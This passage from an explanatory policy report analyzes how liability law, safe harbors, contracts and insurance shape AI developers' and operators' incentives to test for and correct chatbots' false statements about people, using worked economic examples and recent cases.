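| Hawley and Murphy bill | Introduced | Liability for hacking by agents | No |
| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation in September | Duty to prevent catastrophe | No |

### Which responses would satisfy each condition

None of the enacted laws was written mainly to address false statements about people. A legislature that wanted a safe harbor covering such statements would have to decide which of the five responses should qualify a developer for protection.

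| Response | Disclaimer | Documented process | Tested error rate | Correction after notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy training | No | Yes, if the firm keeps records | Yes, if errors fall far enough | Rarely, since the firm can't prove the falsehood is gone |
| Abstention | No | Yes, if the firm keeps records | Yes, too easily if the test ignores correct answers | Partly, since the system may answer again when confident |
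| Grounding | No | Yes, if the firm keeps records | Yes, if the text matches its sources | Yes, if a reliable page gives the truth |
| Disclaimers | Yes | Partly, as a statement of known limits | No | No |
| Blanket refusal | No | Yes, if the firm keeps records | Yes, unless the test counts correct answers | Yes, immediately |

A safe harbor that required only a documented process would protect a firm for almost any response to its risks that it wrote down, so it would give the firm little reason to choose a good one. It might still help a careless firm that had never listed its risks. A safe harbor that required only a disclaimer would reward firms just for posting the notice.

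A correction procedure would help people such as Brian Hood, who know what a chatbot has said about them, but it cannot help people who never learn of the falsehood. Another drawback, as the worked example shows, is that developers can comply most easily by blocking the person's name. A better rule would protect the developer only if its system stopped repeating the false claim and still answered ordinary questions about the person. Under that rule, Holmen or MacIsaac could get a truthful answer instead of an error message. The developer would need some time to investigate, because some complainants will want true statements removed.

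A test can catch errors that nobody reports. To test for false accusations, a certifier could ask the system about several thousand people, including private people with no criminal record and public figures with well-documented criminal records. It would count the accusations the system invented and the true facts it withheld. Keeping the names secret and changing them regularly would make it harder for developers to train for the test. The certifier could also use software to compare summaries with the pages they cite, as Xu and colleagues did.

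The strongest design would combine this test with a correction procedure and give the developer a presumption of reasonable care instead of full immunity. A person the system defamed could still win by showing that the developer had ignored a complaint or published a statement that its own sources contradicted. But developers would be unlikely to take the test voluntarily while defamation claims remain rare, so a legislature would have to make it compulsory, or make it much easier for victims to discover false answers and sue.

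## Effects on testing, record-keeping and disclosure

A developer that tests how often its system invents accusations gets a number it can act on, but also creates a document that a claimant can use against it. In an American lawsuit, each side can normally demand the other's relevant internal records before trial, a process called discovery. Suppose a firm asks its chatbot about 5,000 private people and finds that the chatbot falsely accuses 40 of them of crimes. If the firm releases the chatbot anyway, the test report is good evidence that it knew about the problem. Without the test, a claimant would have to pay an expert to measure the error rate, and would still have trouble proving what the firm knew.

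### When a firm gains by learning about a risk

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyzes whether liability gives firms good reasons to find out how dangerous their activities are. According to the summary of its result in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), strict liability leads firms to learn as much as they should, while negligence may or may not, depending on whether the court judges only how much care the firm took or also whether it should have learned more.

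Suppose a chatbot that answers questions about people causes either $400,000 or $40,000 of harm a year, and the firm thinks there is a 25 percent chance of the higher figure. Assume that every victim files a claim and that the firm keeps the service running. Grounding the chatbot's answers costs $120,000 and prevents 60 percent of the harm, so it is worth buying only if the higher figure is right. A $10,000 test would reveal which figure is right.

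Without the test, doing nothing is best for society, with $130,000 of expected harm, because grounding would bring the total cost to $172,000. With the test, the firm grounds its answers only when it needs to, and the expected total falls to $110,000. The test would be worth buying at any price below $30,000. The table shows the firm's own expected costs under four rules, in thousands of dollars.

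| Rule | Cost without the test | Cost with the test | Most the firm would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 130 | 110 | 30 |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm knew | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Negligence, judged by the true risk | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Negligence, with failure to run a worthwhile test also counted as careless | 130 | 40 | 30 |

The strictly liable firm makes the right choice because, as Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, explains, its total costs equal society's.

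If the court considers only what the firm knew, a firm that hasn't run the test reasonably believes that grounding isn't worth the money, so it owes nothing when people are harmed. A bad test result would oblige it to spend $120,000, so it would turn down even a free test.

If the court judges the firm by the true risk, regardless of what the firm knew, the firm has too much incentive to investigate that risk. It would pay up to $70,000 for information worth $30,000 to society, because it ignores the harm that remains after grounding. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that Kaplow and Shavell argued similarly in another 1992 paper that firms learn too much because those that meet the standard escape liability.

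Insurance can weaken these incentives. Suppose a strictly liable firm that hasn't tested can insure against all damages for $130,000, the expected amount. Even a free test would replace that certain cost with a 25 percent chance of paying $280,000 for grounding and a higher premium, and a 75 percent chance of paying $40,000. The average cost is lower, but a firm that dislikes risk may prefer the certain one. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that, when insurance is available, learning can leave a firm worse off under both strict liability and negligence. This seems more likely for a small developer than for one that could pay $280,000 out of a day's revenue.

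The advantage of strict liability also shrinks when few victims claim. If only one harm in twenty leads to a claim, even a high-risk firm won't pay for grounding, so a test wouldn't change its decision. If the test report leaked and the other victims learned what the chatbot had said about them, the firm's damages could rise to $400,000. Strict liability therefore stops a firm from gaining by not knowing about its own carelessness, but the firm can still gain when victims don't know what its chatbot said about them.

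### Which knowledge counts against a developer

American defamation suits by public figures come closest to a rule under which ignorance protects a developer from liability, because actual malice depends on what the defendant knew. But courts distinguish between knowing that a system makes mistakes and knowing that a particular statement is wrong. In Walters, OpenAI had told its users that ChatGPT made mistakes, and Judge Cason did not treat that general knowledge as actual malice.

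A federal appeals court made a similar distinction in a copyright case, *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012). YouTube's staff had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of the videos people watched contained copyrighted material. The court held that the estimate alone did not show that YouTube knew about particular infringing videos, though internal emails about specific clips might. If courts treat chatbots the same way, a developer can measure its overall error rate fairly safely, but keeping the list of 40 names is risky. The developer would then have a reason to keep the total and discard the names, even though it needs them to correct the answers.

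A developer that deliberately avoids learning about a risk is in more legal danger than one that never thought to test for it. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), an Ohio newspaper had accused a candidate for judge of misconduct without interviewing a key witness or listening to a recording he had given it. The Supreme Court said that failing to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice, but that "purposeful avoidance of the truth" is different. An email in which a manager cancels a test for fear of what it might reveal could therefore do a developer more damage than the test. Outsiders will find it hard to prove whether a developer avoided a test or never thought of it.

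Ignorance is a weaker defense against private claimants, because under negligence a court can ask what the developer should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. A court that extended this reasoning to chatbots would apply the last rule in the table. That rule works best for tests that are cheap and well known, such as asking a chatbot about several thousand people. If nobody has thought of a test, a claimant can hardly argue that the developer was careless to skip it.

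Walters also shows that records can help a defendant. OpenAI had worked on reducing errors, so its expert could describe that work as evidence. But Cason credited the effort without requiring a measured error rate. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to document its training program in detail and say as little as possible about the errors that remain.

Deleting records later is risky for developers, because American courts can penalize a party for destroying evidence once it should have expected a lawsuit. Courts have much less power over a firm that never collected the evidence.

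### Ramakrishnan's case for regulation before release

Liability can discourage AI developers from doing research that would make their models safer. Society depends on the leading developers to discover the new and poorly understood risks of their models, because few outsiders have the access or knowledge to do it. But a developer that investigates such a risk and publishes its findings gives future claimants evidence. Ramakrishnan therefore calls liability "in certain respects perverse" as a way of governing advanced AI. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability but argues that neither can solve this problem.

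He thinks no change to the liability rules, whether by judges or legislators, would be enough. He wants regulation that applies before harm occurs, with government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts making sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks. A developer required to test would no longer gain by choosing not to learn about the risks. Regulators could also order research into a danger that no court would yet blame a firm for missing.

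Ramakrishnan is mainly concerned with dangers such as biological catastrophe, and his argument is weaker when applied to chatbots' false statements. Outsiders can ask a chatbot about people and count the errors, but only the developer's logs would show how often it has accused real people of crimes in private conversations with other users. His argument applies better to those logs than to the error rate on a standard test.

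Ramakrishnan also describes a gap in negligence law that can leave developers without liability for some false answers. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer, because the law requires care to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. When developers aren't liable for such losses, liability law gives them no reason to measure them. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to cases where the system does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

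### How complaint-based duties change spending

Some rules make a developer liable only after someone has told it about a falsehood. This is useful for statements about private people, because the person who complains usually knows the truth and the developer often can't find it any other way. It also avoids punishing a developer for an error it could not have known about.

A rule that requires a developer to act only on complaints gives it little reason to prevent errors. Suppose a chatbot makes false statements about 1,000 people a year, doing $400 of harm to each, and 50 of them complain. The firm spends $500 investigating and fixing each complaint, or $25,000 a year, and owes nothing to the other 950 people, who bear $380,000 of harm. Grounding the chatbot's answers in source documents would prevent 60 percent of the errors at a cost of $120,000, but it would save the firm only $15,000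 by preventing 30 complaints. The firm therefore hires complaint staff and leaves the system as it is. Grounding would pay for itself only if each complaint cost the firm at least $4,000.

The firm can save more by making complaints harder to submit. Google, for example, referred the Munich publisher to an online form. A large company has good reasons to want complaints in one place, but a rule that counted only complaints sent through the company's own form would reward it for hiding the form. A better rule would count any clear notice that reaches the company.

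Complaints can also reveal why a system fails. If 30 of 50 complaints come from people who share a name with a convicted criminal, the firm has found a fault in how its search separates people, and fixing it would also help victims who never complained. Under a rule that covers only reported statements, the firm has no legal reason to look for the pattern, and an internal report about it could help the next claimant. The monitoring test that New York University's clinic proposed in Walters would reverse this incentive, because a firm that ignored the pattern could be negligent for failing to monitor its product.

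### Protecting repairs and reports

In American law, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already generally stops a claimant from using a fix made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent or that its product was defective. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT after Holmen's exchange. An American claimant harmed before that change couldn't use it to prove negligence, but could use it to show that a better design was possible if OpenAI denied this.

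Federal courts have generally held that Rule 407 covers a repair but not the investigation that led to it. The rule therefore does little to protect testing. A developer can improve its system without creating proof of fault, but its study of what went wrong may still be shown to the jury.

California restricts the use of later repairs as evidence against a defendant, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court refused to apply that rule to strict liability claims. It thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place and face many more lawsuits just to keep one claimant from mentioning the repair. This argument works well for a false claim that a chatbot repeats to thousands of users. It is weaker for voluntary tests, since a firm that skips a test may never face the lawsuits that the results would have encouraged.

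The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally prevents claimants from obtaining the safety reports that hospitals prepare for approved outside organizations, but claimants can still get the patient's original medical record. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's test reports while letting claimants obtain the AI's false answer, the complaint about it and the developer's reply. But claimants already struggle to prove what a developer did wrong, and the protected reports would contain some of the best evidence. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting only developers that publish their overall error rates.

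On 12 November 2026, officials of President Trump's AI task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months to encourage companies to report serious security incidents. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the officials said the standards for taking regulatory action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. In October, the task force had warned developers to report and fix incidents or face unspecified consequences.

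The meeting was closed, and accounts differ on which companies would benefit. Emergent describes them as AI companies. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes them as companies that are affected by AI-driven cyberattacks and report in good faith. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) cites Reuters on efforts to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. A bank reporting an attack faces a very different problem from a developer reporting a fault in its own model.

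On any of these accounts, the recommendation concerns regulators, not private lawsuits. An agency can agree not to fine a company, but a victim can still sue, and the company's report could become evidence unless a statute protects it. Emergent's description of the policy as a "12-month liability safe harbor" is therefore too broad. The policy would do almost nothing for an American developer worried about defamation, since private claimants bring those suits. Leniency from regulators would matter more in Europe, where a data protection authority could fine OpenAI over Holmen's complaint.

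Outside testing doesn't depend on a developer's willingness to investigate itself. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the task force and AI company leaders set an end-of-month deadline on 3 December for hiring external safety auditors. The deadline is part of a nonbinding accord focused on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended model behavior, so the auditors may never count false accusations.

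Independent researchers can measure errors without an accord. Now that Xu and colleagues have published their audit of AI Overviews, Google would find it hard to argue in court that it couldn't know how often its summaries go beyond their sources.

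## Who bears the cost: developers, operators and insurers

Many false answers reach people through an operator, such as a doctor, a law firm or an airline that uses a developer's model in its own work. The operator can catch an error before it does harm, but only the developer can make the model err less often. If the law makes only one of them pay, the other has less reason to be careful.

### A doctor, a developer and a check

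De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert who uses AI to choose between a safe course and a risky one, such as a doctor choosing between an established drug and surgery. In their numerical example, surgery is worth 4 to the doctor and the drug is worth 0. There is a 30 percent chance that surgery would cause the patient a harm of 20 and the doctor a reputational loss of 4. Without advice, she prescribes the drug, because surgery has an expected loss of 0.3 × 24, or 7.2, which is more than its value of 4.

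The AI then makes a recommendation. The AI's accuracy is the probability that this recommendation rests on sound information and is therefore right. Otherwise the recommendation is a hallucination, which is right half the time by luck. The doctor can check a recommendation at a cost of 0.2. The check exposes 80 percent of hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.

Everyone knows the baseline accuracy of the technology. The developer can pay to raise it, but the doctor can't see whether it has done so. De Chiara and colleagues compare three rules:

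- operator liability: the doctor pays for the patient's harm
- developer liability: the developer pays if the doctor followed its AI's recommendation
- conditional liability: the developer pays if the doctor checked the recommendation, and otherwise she pays

Under operator liability, the doctor checks exactly when society would want her to, because she bears both the cost of checking and the harm. In the example, she ignores the AI if its accuracy is below 0.14, checks its favorable recommendations between 0.14 and 0.89, and trusts it without checking above 0.89. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because the price it can charge depends on the accuracy the doctor expects, and improvements she can't see don't change what she expects.

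Under developer liability, the developer improves the AI until the next improvement would cost more than it saves in damages. The doctor now risks only her reputation, so in this example she follows every favorable recommendation without checking it.

The table shows the example at three baselines. Joint profit is what the doctor and developer earn together after paying damages for the patient's harm. It equals the gain to society if damages fully compensate patients.

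| Baseline accuracy | Rule | Final accuracy | Does the doctor check? | Chance of harm | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Operator | 0.50 | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | Developer | 0.63 | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | Conditional | 0.53 | Yes | 1.4% | 1.19 |
| 0.8 | Operator | 0.80 | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 0.8 | Developer | 0.89 | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 0.8 | Conditional | 0.82 | Yes | 0.5% | 2.10 |
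| 0.9 | Operator | 0.90 | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 0.9 | Developer | 0.98 | No | 0.3% | 2.60 |
| 0.9 | Conditional | 0.92 | Yes | 0.3% | 2.40 |

Developer liability becomes better than operator liability at a baseline of about 0.65. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that operator liability can be better only when it leads the expert to check, and that developer liability is always better once the baseline is high enough. The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves.

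At a baseline of 0.8, developer liability yields a higher joint profit than operator liability, even though patients are harmed nearly three times as often. The doctor saves the cost of checking and no longer discards hallucinations that happen to be right. These gains outweigh the extra harm in the joint profit, but joint profit includes harm only when somebody pays for it. It therefore overstates the benefit to society when few patients claim.

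A low claim rate also weakens operator liability. At a baseline of 0.5, the doctor checks only if she expects to pay for more than about 57 percent of the harm she causes. If only one patient in twenty claimed, she wouldn't check, and a liable developer would invest a twentieth as much in accuracy as it would if every patient claimed.

### Drawbacks of conditional liability

Conditional liability does well in the table because the doctor checks and the developer still has some reason to invest. But the doctor must be able to prove that she checked, and sometimes what the check found. De Chiara and colleagues warn that the resulting litigation could cost too much.

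The rule can also produce useless checks. Even when the risk is low enough that the doctor would follow the AI without checking, a check that finds nothing moves liability to the developer. Her gain from checking is the damages multiplied by the chance of harm and by the chance that the check misses the error, so she gains more from a worse check. A law firm under such a rule might have a junior employee glance at every citation and sign a form.

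### When better technology does more harm

A better baseline can make outcomes worse under developer liability. For example, if the doctor's own loss from failed surgery rises to 20, the patient's harm rises to 40, and accuracy becomes four times as costly to improve, the doctor cares enough about her reputation to check unless she expects an accuracy above 0.833, even though the developer would pay the damages.

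At a baseline accuracy of 0.82, the developer invests a little, accuracy reaches 0.829, and the doctor checks. At a baseline of 0.83, even that small investment would take accuracy past her threshold, so she stops checking. The developer then has to raise accuracy to 0.875 to limit its damages. The chance of harm still rises from 0.5 to 1.9 percent, and joint profit falls from 1.94 to 1.44. If the doctor were liable instead, she would keep checking until accuracy reached 0.975.

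When doctors are better at checking, developers can also have less reason to make the AI accurate. In the first example, a full point of accuracy would save a liable developer 3 in damages if nobody checked, but only 0.6 if doctors caught 80 percent of hallucinations. Some reduction in accuracy is sensible, but De Chiara and colleagues show that the developer may cut back too far because it ignores the cost to the doctor.

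These results assume that doctors can't see how accurate the AI is. If they could, operator liability would be best on both counts, since doctors would pay more for a better AI and check it when necessary. Published error rates, such as those from Artificial Analysis, now give professional customers some of this information, which strengthens the case for operator liability in law and medicine, at least on the subjects the tests cover.

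The model doesn't fit every false answer, because in it the AI always answers and the user is a professional who can check. The people who canceled Ashley MacIsaac's concert were ordinary readers of a search summary, so Google's false answer reached them directly, without an operator in between.

### Passing the cost through the price

A liable developer may also raise its price. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models a provider that sells access to its language model to several firms, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. The firms bargain with it over the access fee, add their own safety training and then compete for customers. Accidents, such as bad advice about canceling a booking, cost the firms money.

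Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its training helps every firm but it keeps only part of the gain when it bargains with each of them. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid for more training, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

In the main model only the firms pay for accidents. When Tsoy adds liability for the provider, total safety investment rises or falls with this product:

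(1 − a − w − a′) × (b + b′)

Here 1 is the most that any customer would pay for the firms' service, w is the cost of running the AI, a is the cost that remains after perfect training, and b is the accident cost that training can reduce. The new liability adds a′ to a and b′ to b.

Suppose a + w is 0.5 and b is 0.02, so their product is 0.01. A new liability that adds b′ = 0.005 to b and subtracts a′ = 0.05 from a + w raises the product to 0.01125, and investment grows. If a′ is 0.15 instead, the product falls to 0.00875 and investment shrinks, because a less profitable industry has less to gain from safety.

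For false answers, the unavoidable costs would include damages for errors that no training can remove and the cost of defending weak lawsuits. The model therefore supports rules that make developers pay mainly for errors they could have prevented. The Munich court compared a summary with its sources, which is closer to such a rule than strict liability for every false statement would be.

Tsoy finds that investment and profits stay the same if the law only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider. The provider charges a higher fee to cover its new costs, and the firms cover the increase with what they save on damages.

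This seems to contradict De Chiara and colleagues, who find that it matters a great deal who is liable. The results differ because of what customers know. In Tsoy's model, firms know how much the provider has spent on safety before they agree on a fee, and in the version with provider liability, the two sides can also bargain over the firms' own safety spending. They can therefore settle by contract what the doctor in De Chiara's model can't. Moving liability to developers should matter most where customers can't judge accuracy themselves. It should also matter where the developer has no fee to raise, as with a free chatbot.

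Tsoy also disputes the finding of Laufer and colleagues that a weak minimum standard can reduce safety. In Tsoy's model, a minimum for either the provider or the firms never lowers total investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the model used by Laufer and colleagues, which has simpler costs and leaves out competing firms and explicit bargaining. Very strict standards can still drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to give up the AI.

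### Contracts that move liability to the operator

Even after a court has assigned liability, a contract can move it to another party. Under the May 2025 version of its business contract, OpenAI does not promise that its models' output will be accurate, and the customer is solely responsible for evaluating it. The contract limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions such as gross negligence. The customer also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs when a third party brings a claim related to the customer's application or content, and the contract treats the model's output as part of that content.

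Suppose a travel agency pays OpenAI $20,000 a year, and its chatbot tells a user that a hotel owner is a convicted thief. If the owner sues OpenAI and wins, the agency would have to reimburse OpenAI for the damages and its legal fees. If the agency sued OpenAI over its own losses, it could normally recover no more than the $20,000 it paid over twelve months, and nothing for lost profits. That limit does not apply to what the agency would owe OpenAI. Anthropic's business terms have a similar twelve-month limit, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

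These clauses turn developer liability back into operator liability. If customers can't see how accurate the model is, the clauses also remove the developer's reason to improve it. De Chiara and colleagues note that many legal systems, including the EU's, forbid contract terms that limit a firm's product liability. But these bans mainly protect the injured person's claim and don't necessarily stop one firm from reimbursing another.

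A liability limit based on fees does not vary with the harm a customer's use could cause. Two customers could each buy a $20,000 subscription, one to write advertisements and the other to calculate drug doses, and the most the developer could owe would be the same for each.

### Copyright promises that require a filter

For copyright, developers have made the opposite promise. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the company covers its business customers when a third party claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. The earlier business contract exempts this promise from the liability limit. A customer loses the protection if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant citation, filtering or safety features, or if it knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Trial versions are not covered.

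Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* is more specific. A business that builds a writing tool on Microsoft's service must:

- instruct the model not to infringe copyright
- turn on a filter that blocks protected text
- turn on a shield against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules
- test the tool for copied material, fix significant problems and keep the report

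If somebody sues, a business customer has to prove to Microsoft that it met all of Microsoft's requirements. When Microsoft adds a requirement for existing services, customers generally have six months to comply.

Microsoft's promise can make a filter worthwhile for a customer that would otherwise switch it off. Suppose the filter costs a business $3,000 a year by wrongly blocking useful text. The business faces a 1 in 200 chance of a $1 million claim, an expected cost of $5,000, and the filter halves that risk. Without the promise, the filter saves $2,500, which is less than it costs. With the promise, keeping the filter on saves the full $5,000 because Microsoft covers the remaining risk.

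Microsoft then bears the remaining $2,500 of risk. Under this promise, Microsoft loses money if it requires a filter that doesn't work, whereas a statutory safe harbor leaves victims to bear whatever harm the required precaution fails to prevent. De Chiara and colleagues add that such a promise can commit Microsoft to invest more in avoiding infringement, even though customers can't observe the investment.

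Neither promise covers false statements. OpenAI's covers only intellectual property, and Microsoft's excluded defamation when it was first announced, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft announces Copilot Copyright Commitment*. One likely reason is that software can compare an output with known protected text but may have nothing to check a false claim about a private person against.

Grounded answers are an exception, because software can compare them with the pages they cite. A developer could promise to pay defamation claims over grounded answers if the customer kept that check running. This would give customers a reason to choose grounding and the developer a reason to make the check reliable.

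### What insurers can do

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when buying insurance reduces harm. Insurance normally makes a firm less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, an effect called moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by making the firm pay part of each loss, basing the premium on the firm's own risk, inspecting the firm, and refusing to cover firms that don't follow certain practices. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

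In the worked example of a chatbot that answers questions about people, grounding cost $115,000 more than a disclaimer and prevented $220,000 more harm. If every victim claimed and the service earned enough to stay open, an insurer that inspected the system could charge $220,000 less for the grounded version, and the firm would choose it. An insurer that charged the same premium for both would remove the firm's reason to ground its answers.

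Inspection also avoids a weakness of negligence rules, under which firms skip precautions that a judge can't see. An insurer can ask for a system's error rates and confidence thresholds before anyone gets hurt, and refuse cover if it doesn't get them. But an insurer cares about claims rather than harm, so it would give the same discount for blocking the names of people likely to sue as for preventing harm. Trout reports that critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers, and encouraging firms to tick boxes or hide information.

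Trout expects insurers to help most where an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt people other than customers. For faulty products and small risks, customers already punish careless firms, so insurers have less to correct. That reasoning fails for someone like MacIsaac, who was not a customer and whose harm was small by Trout's standards.

Trout favors a law requiring the leading AI developers to buy insurance against catastrophic risks, and a single specialized insurer for them, ideally one they own together. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Trout thinks this arrangement is unlikely to arise without legislation. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the research. The plan deliberately leaves out routine losses, so it would not directly reduce false accusations.

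### The exclusions of 2026

American insurers, by contrast, have mostly stopped covering AI losses. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that businesses had relied on "silent AI" cover, meaning ordinary policies that paid for AI losses because they did not exclude them. Insurers became uneasy because one error can produce thousands of identical claims. In Lyons's example, a faulty AI inspection system passes an entire defective production run. Insurers also have little claims history on which to base prices.

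In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms for American general liability policies, released optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which normally includes libel. By April, five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to adopt these forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

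By midyear, a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states. That figure counts filings, so it doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, adds that state-approved insurers offered no replacement cover. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, also reports exclusions in errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professionals such as lawyers for mistakes in their work.

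General liability is the policy that ordinary businesses buy, so these exclusions fall mainly on operators. They apply however careful the operator is, and a hotel that checks every chatbot answer against its sources loses the same cover as one that checks nothing. An insurer that has excluded AI losses has no reason to inspect the chatbot or suggest a better one. The hotel can regain full cover only by avoiding generative AI or finding another policy, so the exclusion encourages operators to avoid the technology almost entirely.

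An uninsured operator that can afford to pay has a strong reason to be careful, since it bears every loss. Insurance exclusions may therefore make large companies check more. They hurt small companies more, which lose both the cover and the insurer's advice.

The exclusions may not last. Lyons compares them with the way insurers excluded hacking losses from standard policies about twenty years ago, then covered them through dedicated cyber insurance. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are already writing explicit AI cover into major commercial policies. The conditions in those policies could influence operators' choices more than any lawsuit has so far.

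### Firms too small to pay

A firm can't pay more in damages than it owns, and economists call it judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages it might owe. In the accident model, a strictly liable firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize x + p(x)H, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and H is the harm. If its assets A are less than H, it minimizes x + p(x)A instead. Each additional dollar of care then saves it less than it would if it could pay in full, so a firm that can pay only a quarter of the harm behaves as if the harm were a quarter as large.

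Sarel gives the example of a $100 review that cuts the chance of a $20,000 harm from 10 to 9 percent. Under strict liability, a developer with $8,000 in assets would skip the review because it would reduce its expected liability by only $80. The review is worth doing only for a firm with more than $10,000 in assets.

Negligence gives developers with few assets a stronger incentive to take precautions. If the court requires the review, a developer that skips it faces a 10 percent chance of losing everything it has, and one that does the review owes nothing. The review is therefore worth doing for any developer with more than $1,000. This advantage applies only to precautions a court can observe, and a poor firm is even less likely than a rich one to take the others voluntarily.

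Google and OpenAI could pay even the $24.7 million in losses that Wolf River Electric alleges. The defendants who cannot pay damages are mainly start-ups and small operators. Their inability to pay also weakens the contracts that developers rely on, because a travel agency's promise to repay OpenAI is worth no more than the agency's assets and insurance.

De Chiara and colleagues assume that both sides can pay in full. If either couldn't, they say, the best rule would change, and regulation before any harm occurs might be necessary. They also cite a 2005 paper by Hay and Spier, which found that it can be desirable to hold a manufacturer liable for the part of the harm that its customers can't pay for. Such a rule would give an AI developer a reason to ask small customers for proof of insurance before selling them access, but the 2026 exclusions have made that proof harder to get.
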